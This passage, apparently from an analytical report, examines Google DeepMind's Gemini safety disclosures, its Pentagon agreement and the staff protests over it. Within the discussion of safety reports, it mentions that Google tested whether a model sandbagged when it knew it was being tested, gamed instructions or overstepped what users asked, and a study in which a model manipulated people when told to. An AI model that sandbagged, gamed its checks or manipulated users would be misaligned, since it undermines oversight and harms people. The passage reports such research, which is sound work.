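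Google later reported how two generations of Gemini performed on the same hacking tests. On 76 puzzles of the kind used in student competitions, Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved 28 and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62. Neither model completed any of 13 more realistic challenges. The results were good evidence that these models could not carry out a serious cyberattack alone, but the rapid improvement on the easier puzzles suggested that the same tests would soon be inadequate.

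These reports are evidence against a simple version of the diversion prediction. The merged laboratory was racing to catch up with OpenAI, yet its safety researchers tested the company's main product and published the results. The results were reassuring, however, so publishing them did Google little harm.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free of charge, but published nothing about safety testing. *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, calls the model arguably the most capable that any company had released by then. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card, the public document describing a model's tests and known limits, because the company considered the release "experimental".

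On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson gave Fortune (2025) a different explanation, saying that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later, the card still had not appeared. Fortune saw the delay as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul, Google had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being open about how it assessed their risks.

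Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report only "once per model family". Bankston worried that the company might stop reporting separate results for specialized versions, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on.

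Google revised the card on 9 May, 45 days after the release. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. In that report, published in June, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had first released without any safety information, had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Crossing the threshold did not mean that the model was too dangerous to release, but the Seoul commitments were supposed to make this kind of fact public.

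In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers from several parties signed an open letter to Google DeepMind that PauseAI had organized. They accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments and setting a dangerous precedent. They asked it to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers for each model and say when they tested it.

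Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by the British government's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. This reply addressed whether Google had tested the model, but the lawmakers had mainly complained about when it disclosed the tests. Time reported that the British institute received the model only after its public release.

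Much of the disagreement is about whether a free, experimental model counts as released. Google had a practical argument, since an experimental model may change within weeks and a detailed report would soon be out of date. But people can misuse a model whether or not it is labeled experimental. Google's definition is now closer to the lawmakers' view, because version 3.1 of the framework counts any release to people outside the company as an external deployment. This definition determines when Google must test a model, but it doesn't set a deadline for publishing the results.

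The episode is probably the best evidence of product pressure in Google's release record. Google had the staff and the tests, and it had reported similar results for earlier models, so no scientific obstacle prevented it from publishing a short summary on 25 March. It's still unclear whether anyone on a safety team asked for a summary and was overruled, or whether the reporting process had failed to keep up with faster launches.

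Google improved on the "once per model family" policy. On 1 August 2025 it issued a separate card, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), for a version that spends longer reasoning. The current framework also deals with part of Bankston's objection. After each new round of post-training, Google checks whether the model has gained meaningful abilities, and it repeats the full assessment if the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A specialized version that behaved worse without becoming more capable might not trigger a new assessment.

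### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and published its model card the same day and a separate framework report that month. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it includes more essential information than previous cards. The framework report set out the threats Google had considered in each area and how it had tested for them.

Google released Gemini 4 in stages. On 30 September 2026, it gave the first model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the same day that the model would be "rolling out soon". Google made it generally available on 13 October, the date on both the model card and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post about the model's safety and security.

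Google's accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It covers outside testing for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and the strength of Google's safeguards against determined users. Google also examined whether the model could tell it was being tested and was deliberately underperforming, which would make every other result less trustworthy. The report came out a few weeks after Google had planned to move some of the staff who test for weapons risks out of the laboratory, and it still has a full section on those risks.

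The longest part is about loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Google found that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research as a whole, but that AI was starting to automate some parts of it, with people still involved. Another section assesses whether the model cheats, games its instructions or oversteps what users have asked it to do. DeepMind's alignment researchers were studying specification gaming in simulated robots years before the merger. By 2026 it was a heading in the safety report for a commercial product, as the proximity prediction would lead one to expect.

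On 28 October, fifteen days after Argon's general release, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a stronger model, Carbon, in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list had no entry for Carbon when its newest item was dated 5 November. Carbon was then available only to selected users, so this omission is much smaller than the one in March 2025, and Google may have given those users safety information privately.

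| Model | First access outside Google | First published test results or model card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | Dangerous capability results, 20 March 2024 | 105 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, to the public | Model card, mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, to the public | Model card, 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to selected partners | Model card and safety post, 13 October 2026 | 13 days, or none from general release |
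| Gemini 4 Carbon | Week of 28 October 2026, to selected partners | Not on the list by 5 November 2026 | At least a week |

The gap for public releases has clearly shrunk, but the pace of releases creates a different problem. Even a report published on time can soon stop describing Google's strongest model. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192*, a weekly newsletter, that Carbon's announcement "largely invalidates" his review of Argon's safety documents, though he thought the review could still be a starting point for judging Carbon. If Google releases a stronger model every few weeks, outside experts may never finish examining one before the next arrives.

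### Has a safety finding delayed a launch?

The best-known delay to a Gemini model had a reported cause other than safety testing. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it the following month. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still unreleased in August. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had not given enough priority to coding. One of them said that Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals moved ahead on coding and agents.

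A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the model was in testing and acknowledged that the company needed to improve in those areas. Testing can include safety tests, so a safety problem remains possible. But the engineers' account fits the independent measurements, which showed Google well behind its rivals in coding. By November, Google DeepMind had listed model cards for several smaller models from the 3.5 series, but none for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google apparently went on to Gemini 4 instead. It was willing to miss three deadlines because the model wasn't competitive enough, but nobody has shown that it has delayed a model this way over safety.

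Safety testing may have changed Gemini models without causing a publicly known delay. Google assesses models at several points in their development, and a team that finds a fault early can fix it before anyone announces a launch date. Outsiders would see the model arrive on time and not know that safety staff had changed it. Companies also have reasons not to disclose that a dangerous result delayed a launch, since doing so would alarm customers and might interest regulators. However, a company accused of neglecting safety would benefit from pointing to a launch it had postponed, and Google did not do so in its answer to the lawmakers.

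The staged release of Gemini 4 comes closest to a delay for safety. A model's hacking skills can help criminals break into a network or help its owner find the weak points, so early access gives defenders time to make repairs. Partners had Argon for 13 days before everyone else. Google planned to release Carbon first to some cyber defenders and then gradually to other trusted partners through the Fairwind Program. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a summary of the launch, reports that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of unreleased models. Google promised developers, businesses and consumers access "as soon as possible" but set no date.

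Google had reason to be careful with Carbon. With its safeguards turned off, the model scored 54.8% on ExploitGym and 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, two tests of security skills. But waiting had a commercial cost, because most customers could not buy a model that had just taken first place in a widely used ranking, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Mowshowitz thought that announcing a model people couldn't use was bad marketing, which counts against the cynical view that the restriction was publicity for a model too powerful to sell.

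Google has not said that a particular test result led to either restriction, or that Carbon would otherwise have gone on general sale in October. It may have planned a staged release from the start, and a chip shortage could produce the same pattern. Even so, Google limited access to its strongest model because of what the model could do, at a time when it badly wanted to catch up, so product pressure does not always prevail.

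### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts uses published documents and companies' survey answers to grade each company on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Google DeepMind received a C− in July 2025 and a C in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ in December, and no company scored above a D for existential safety.

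In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what companies had reported about chemical and biological risks, as part of the evidence for its grades. It rated Anthropic's account of Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed. Anthropic had reported at least ten evaluations, including a trial of whether the model helped people acquire biological weapons. The institute rated Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. Google had given numerical results, compared them with those of other AI models and to some extent with those of people, and stated where the model stood against Google's own framework. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported nothing for its R1 model.

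This kind of rating measures how much a company has disclosed, which only partly indicates how safe its models are. A company that kept excellent tests private would score badly, while one that published many easy tests might score well. The organization behind the rating also campaigns about AI risk and has its own views on what companies should do, although outside experts assign the grades. A small rise, such as Google's from C− to C, could reflect changes in the panel or the questions as well as changes at the company.

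Both sets of grades came at least ten months before the Argon report. The report's length and its sections on outside testing would probably have improved Google's marks for information sharing. They would do less for its governance mark, because Google still decides alone, through a body it has not named, whether a model is safe enough to release.

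## Ethics research and limits on how the models are used

Google DeepMind continued to publish ethics research after the merger, and some of the topics it studied became part of the company's Gemini testing. Over the same period, Google withdrew its public promise not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

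### Research on assistants and manipulation

A year after the merger, Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report of more than 250 pages on AI systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. They treat alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, the company that built it and the rest of society. An assistant is misaligned if it favours one of them too much over another. For example, an assistant asked to book a hotel would wrong the user if it picked a worse hotel because that hotel pays the developer. It would wrong other travellers if it reserved rooms in ten hotels and cancelled nine at the last minute.

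Under this definition, a developer's commercial interest can cause misalignment, a fairly bold claim for a laboratory inside Google to publish. Gabriel and colleagues also warn that people may trust assistants that seem human too much, or become too attached to them. They mostly offer arguments and recommendations, so the report is little help in judging how common these problems are.

Other researchers at the laboratory studied manipulation. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) distinguished persuasion that gives people relevant facts and sound reasons from manipulation, which exploits their biases or misrepresents the facts. They also distinguished harmful outcomes from harm done by the process of persuasion. A chatbot that uses invented statistics to frighten someone into exercising may improve their health, but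 it still bypasses their judgement.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut et al., 2026) measured how manipulation by a language model affects people. More than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India took part in studies about public policy, finance or health. The model used manipulative tactics when the researchers told it to, and it could change participants' beliefs and behaviour. But how often the model used those tactics did not reliably predict how well they worked, and the results varied by subject and country. So a company can't measure the danger just by counting manipulative sentences in transcripts. The experiments are weaker evidence of how Gemini affects ordinary users when nobody has told it to manipulate them.

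This work was useful in Google's release process because the company added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The laboratory also kept recruiting, and in 2026 the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin announced that he was joining with the job title "Philosopher" to work on subjects including machine consciousness and people's relationships with AI.

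Ethics research since the merger has been more closely tied to Gemini than the work of DeepMind Ethics & Society, the pre-merger research unit. It includes large experiments on chatbot users, which the old unit had little reason to run before chatbots had a mass audience. The old unit had no power to stop a project, and there is no public sign that ethics researchers have gained that power since.

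The amount of ethics research still being published suggests that product pressure did not simply displace it, but this evidence is only moderately reassuring. Google publishes no headcount for ethics researchers, and a company that sells an assistant needs to understand trust and manipulation anyway. These works address how AI systems should treat people, but not which customers should have the systems. Some of the staff who studied chatbots' psychological effects were also among the 90 whom Google planned to move to global affairs.

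### The promises against military use

Google once had fixed rules about customers. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that under the 2014 sale agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Taken literally, that rules out far more than weapons, including an intelligence agency using DeepMind's software to translate intercepted messages. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether the condition had an end date or who could waive it.

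Google made broader promises in 2018, after a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to The Next Web, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, and Google let the contract lapse. The company's new AI Principles ruled out certain weapons and kinds of surveillance. That year, DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean also signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

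| Date | Promise or decision | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Condition of DeepMind's sale, as Hassabis describes it | No military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology |
| 2018 | Google's AI Principles | No AI for weapons mainly meant to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| 2018 | Pledge that DeepMind and several of its leaders signed | No part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons |
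| February 2025 | Revised AI Principles | Google removes the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance |
| April 2026 | Pentagon agreement | Google allows any lawful government purpose on classified networks |

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, who had advised DeepMind's ethics unit before he joined Google, announced the revised principles. Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that this can't be true, since Hassabis had just removed two prohibitions from them. Turner is right that the principles changed, because the 2018 prohibitions covered things that Google would refuse whatever the benefits. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighs benefits against harms before it takes on a project.

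The merger probably made the 2014 condition harder to keep. When DeepMind was building Go-playing programs and predicting the shapes of proteins, Google lost almost no business by keeping DeepMind's technology away from armies. Once the merged laboratory built Gemini, the same condition would have barred Google from selling its main AI model to any defence ministry or intelligence agency. But Google had already started returning to defence work. In December 2022, four months before the merger, it won a place on a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, shared with three other companies.

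### The Pentagon agreement

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI and xAI signed agreements.

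Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter whom Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites. The company confirmed that it had amended an existing contract. Shortly afterwards, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named Google among eight companies that would supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. (The War Department is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

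Google has not published the contract. The known wording comes from The Information, and Reuters could not verify it, according to a Reuters account carried by The Jerusalem Post. The parties reportedly agree that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" are not intended uses and "should not" happen. They also agree that Google gains no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

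Lawyers usually write "shall not" to create a duty, while "should not" is closer to advice. The restriction on surveillance covers only domestic surveillance. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what counts as "appropriate" oversight. The phrase may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case mass surveillance would be acceptable with such oversight. The second clause would leave Google with little to enforce if it thought the Pentagon had gone too far.

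So the main limit is the law, which may permit more than people expect. Legal experts told Nolan (2026) that the government can lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers and use AI to combine it into detailed profiles (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Axios reported in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that Congress was far from passing rules on military AI.

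Google also has to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, Axios reported. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan that Google would have to remove any safeguard that prevented the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance, but cautioned that other parts of the contract might undermine that guarantee.

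This affects technical safety research as well as ethics. Google's defences against misuse include filters and probes that its alignment researchers helped to design, and a customer can now ask the company to change such protections. Some changes may be justified, since a military analyst who studies nerve agents needs answers that Gemini should refuse to give the public.

Turner also points out that reading a model's written reasoning helps to catch deception only if someone collects and checks that text. He expects the military to run Gemini on its own isolated computers, where Google's staff can't see it and where nobody will be looking for deception unless the Pentagon trains people to do so. Google told Bloomberg that the deal included access to an API, an interface through which the customer's software sends requests to the model. Turner guesses that Google will provide this interface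 on servers inside the military's network. He is inferring this set-up, and the military could build its own monitoring.

Google defends the deal as ordinary support for national security. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of suppliers. Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, wrote in a memo to staff that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to a Financial Times report relayed by thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). There is a serious argument for this position, because elected governments in a democracy answer for how their armies fight, and few people would want a software company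 to approve each operation. But Google could respect that and still refuse in advance to supply certain uses, as it did in 2018.

### The employees' letter and the union bid

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. Over 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Many worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (News India Times, *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*). This demand was stricter than a ban on weapons, because it would also have excluded harmless classified work. They reasoned that Google could not check whether a rule about use was being followed on a network its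 employees could not see.

A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter later reached about a thousand signatures, but Google kept the contract. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven said protest had become less effective, partly because layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining position and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that people once used to organize.

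In May, staff in London took the more formal step of seeking union recognition. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at the laboratory had voted to seek it for their union and a second one, Unite. They wanted Google to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of its AI and to restore its earlier promise on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body, which DeepMind's founders had wanted in 2014, and for the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

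The 98% figure covers only union members, and Google pointed out that its wider staff had not voted. It declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered to meet through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A union official complained that management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said that it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) relays both statements from WIRED.

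Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that the election had not yet been held and would decide representation for 1,200 people. Earlier reports said about 1,000. If the unions win, Google will have to negotiate with them, but it won't have to give up the Pentagon contract.

### Alex Turner's resignation

Turner, an alignment researcher, spent several months trying to change Google's position from inside the company. In January 2026, after federal agents killed two people, he began by objecting to Google's sale of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, he turned his attention to the military deal.

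Turner wanted someone with enough influence to confront Pichai, and he chose Dean, then Google's chief scientist. He collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to act. He also persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times later reported that the Google signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company. The two men had lunch in March. Turner had hoped Dean would threaten to resign if Google signed.

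By then Turner had written a 25-page proposal. Its contract terms would forbid autonomous targeting without human control but permit uses such as missile defence. A review body under the chief scientist would advise on contracts. Executives could overrule it, but the company would have to disclose this in a yearly report to its AI staff. Google's cloud division, which sells to the government, would hold two of the body's seven seats, and no review could delay a deal by more than ten days. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy managers. He says more junior staff reviewed it and seemed enthusiastic, but the senior managers never gave him an answer. Google signed a few weeks later.

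Turner also asked for help outside the company. He said Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, promised his organization would poll its members on a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion. No poll or statement followed. The office of Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, declined to make a statement. Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June without another job.

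Turner's account is detailed, and he is open about much of what he doesn't know. He won't describe what Dean said at lunch. Because the contract has no binding limits, he infers that Dean never threatened to leave. That inference is weak, since Dean could have made the threat and lost, or argued against the deal without threatening to leave. Turner concedes that the policy managers may have had a legitimate reason for their silence. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so the most he could have achieved was for Google to walk away from the deal. Dean left Google in August to start a company, and there is no public evidence that the contract was the reason.

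Readers of Turner's account disagreed about what it proved. One thought the executives he approached lacked the power he attributed to them, because the administration could threaten Google in private as well as in public. Another called the campaign a petition with no legal force, and said its failure was a reason to distrust petitions and put more effort into enforceable laws. A third suggested that a company might do better to agree and then quietly stall. Turner replied that Google had left itself little room to stall, because it had given up its veto and promised to adjust its safeguards.

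Readers also argued about Anthropic, which Turner cites as proof that a company can refuse. One credited its legal structure, which gives independent trustees a large say. Another doubted that such a structure could hold if the company's leaders wanted to give in. Hassabis had sought an independent board for DeepMind and failed to get one. He later told his biographer that he preferred to build trust and have a seat "at the table" when safety questions came up. Turner thinks the contract shows how little influence that seat gave him. Turner allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but no binding limit is publicly known to have come from his presence.

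### How much of this was product pressure?

Most of the pressure behind the contract came from outside the laboratory. Microsoft and Amazon also made agreements with the Pentagon, and neither had merged a research laboratory into its product business as Google had. Money alone is a poor explanation, because the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Google and its rivals were worth up to $200 million each, which is little for a company of Google's size. Google had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it sells many other things to the government.

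A contract for Gemini is still a product decision, and because of the merger it was also a decision about DeepMind's work. One researcher told Nolan that colleagues had taken pride in "doing AI for good", and that their improvements to the model might now help harm people. A separate DeepMind might have kept some of its research out of such a deal, but the merged laboratory existed to build Gemini, the model the Pentagon wanted.

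The episode gives some idea of how much influence ethical objections had. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of drones. Google cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reported that records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. Two and a half months later, objections from hundreds of employees and a detailed counterproposal led to no known binding limits in the classified agreement. The episode provides little evidence about the quality of ethics research, and Turner and most of the other protesters were not ethics researchers.

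Google may have treated the drone contest and the classified agreement differently because the agreement mattered far more to its relations with the government. A reviewer could also judge and reject the contest's stated purpose, whereas the agreement covers every lawful purpose, and Google may never learn which ones the Pentagon chooses.
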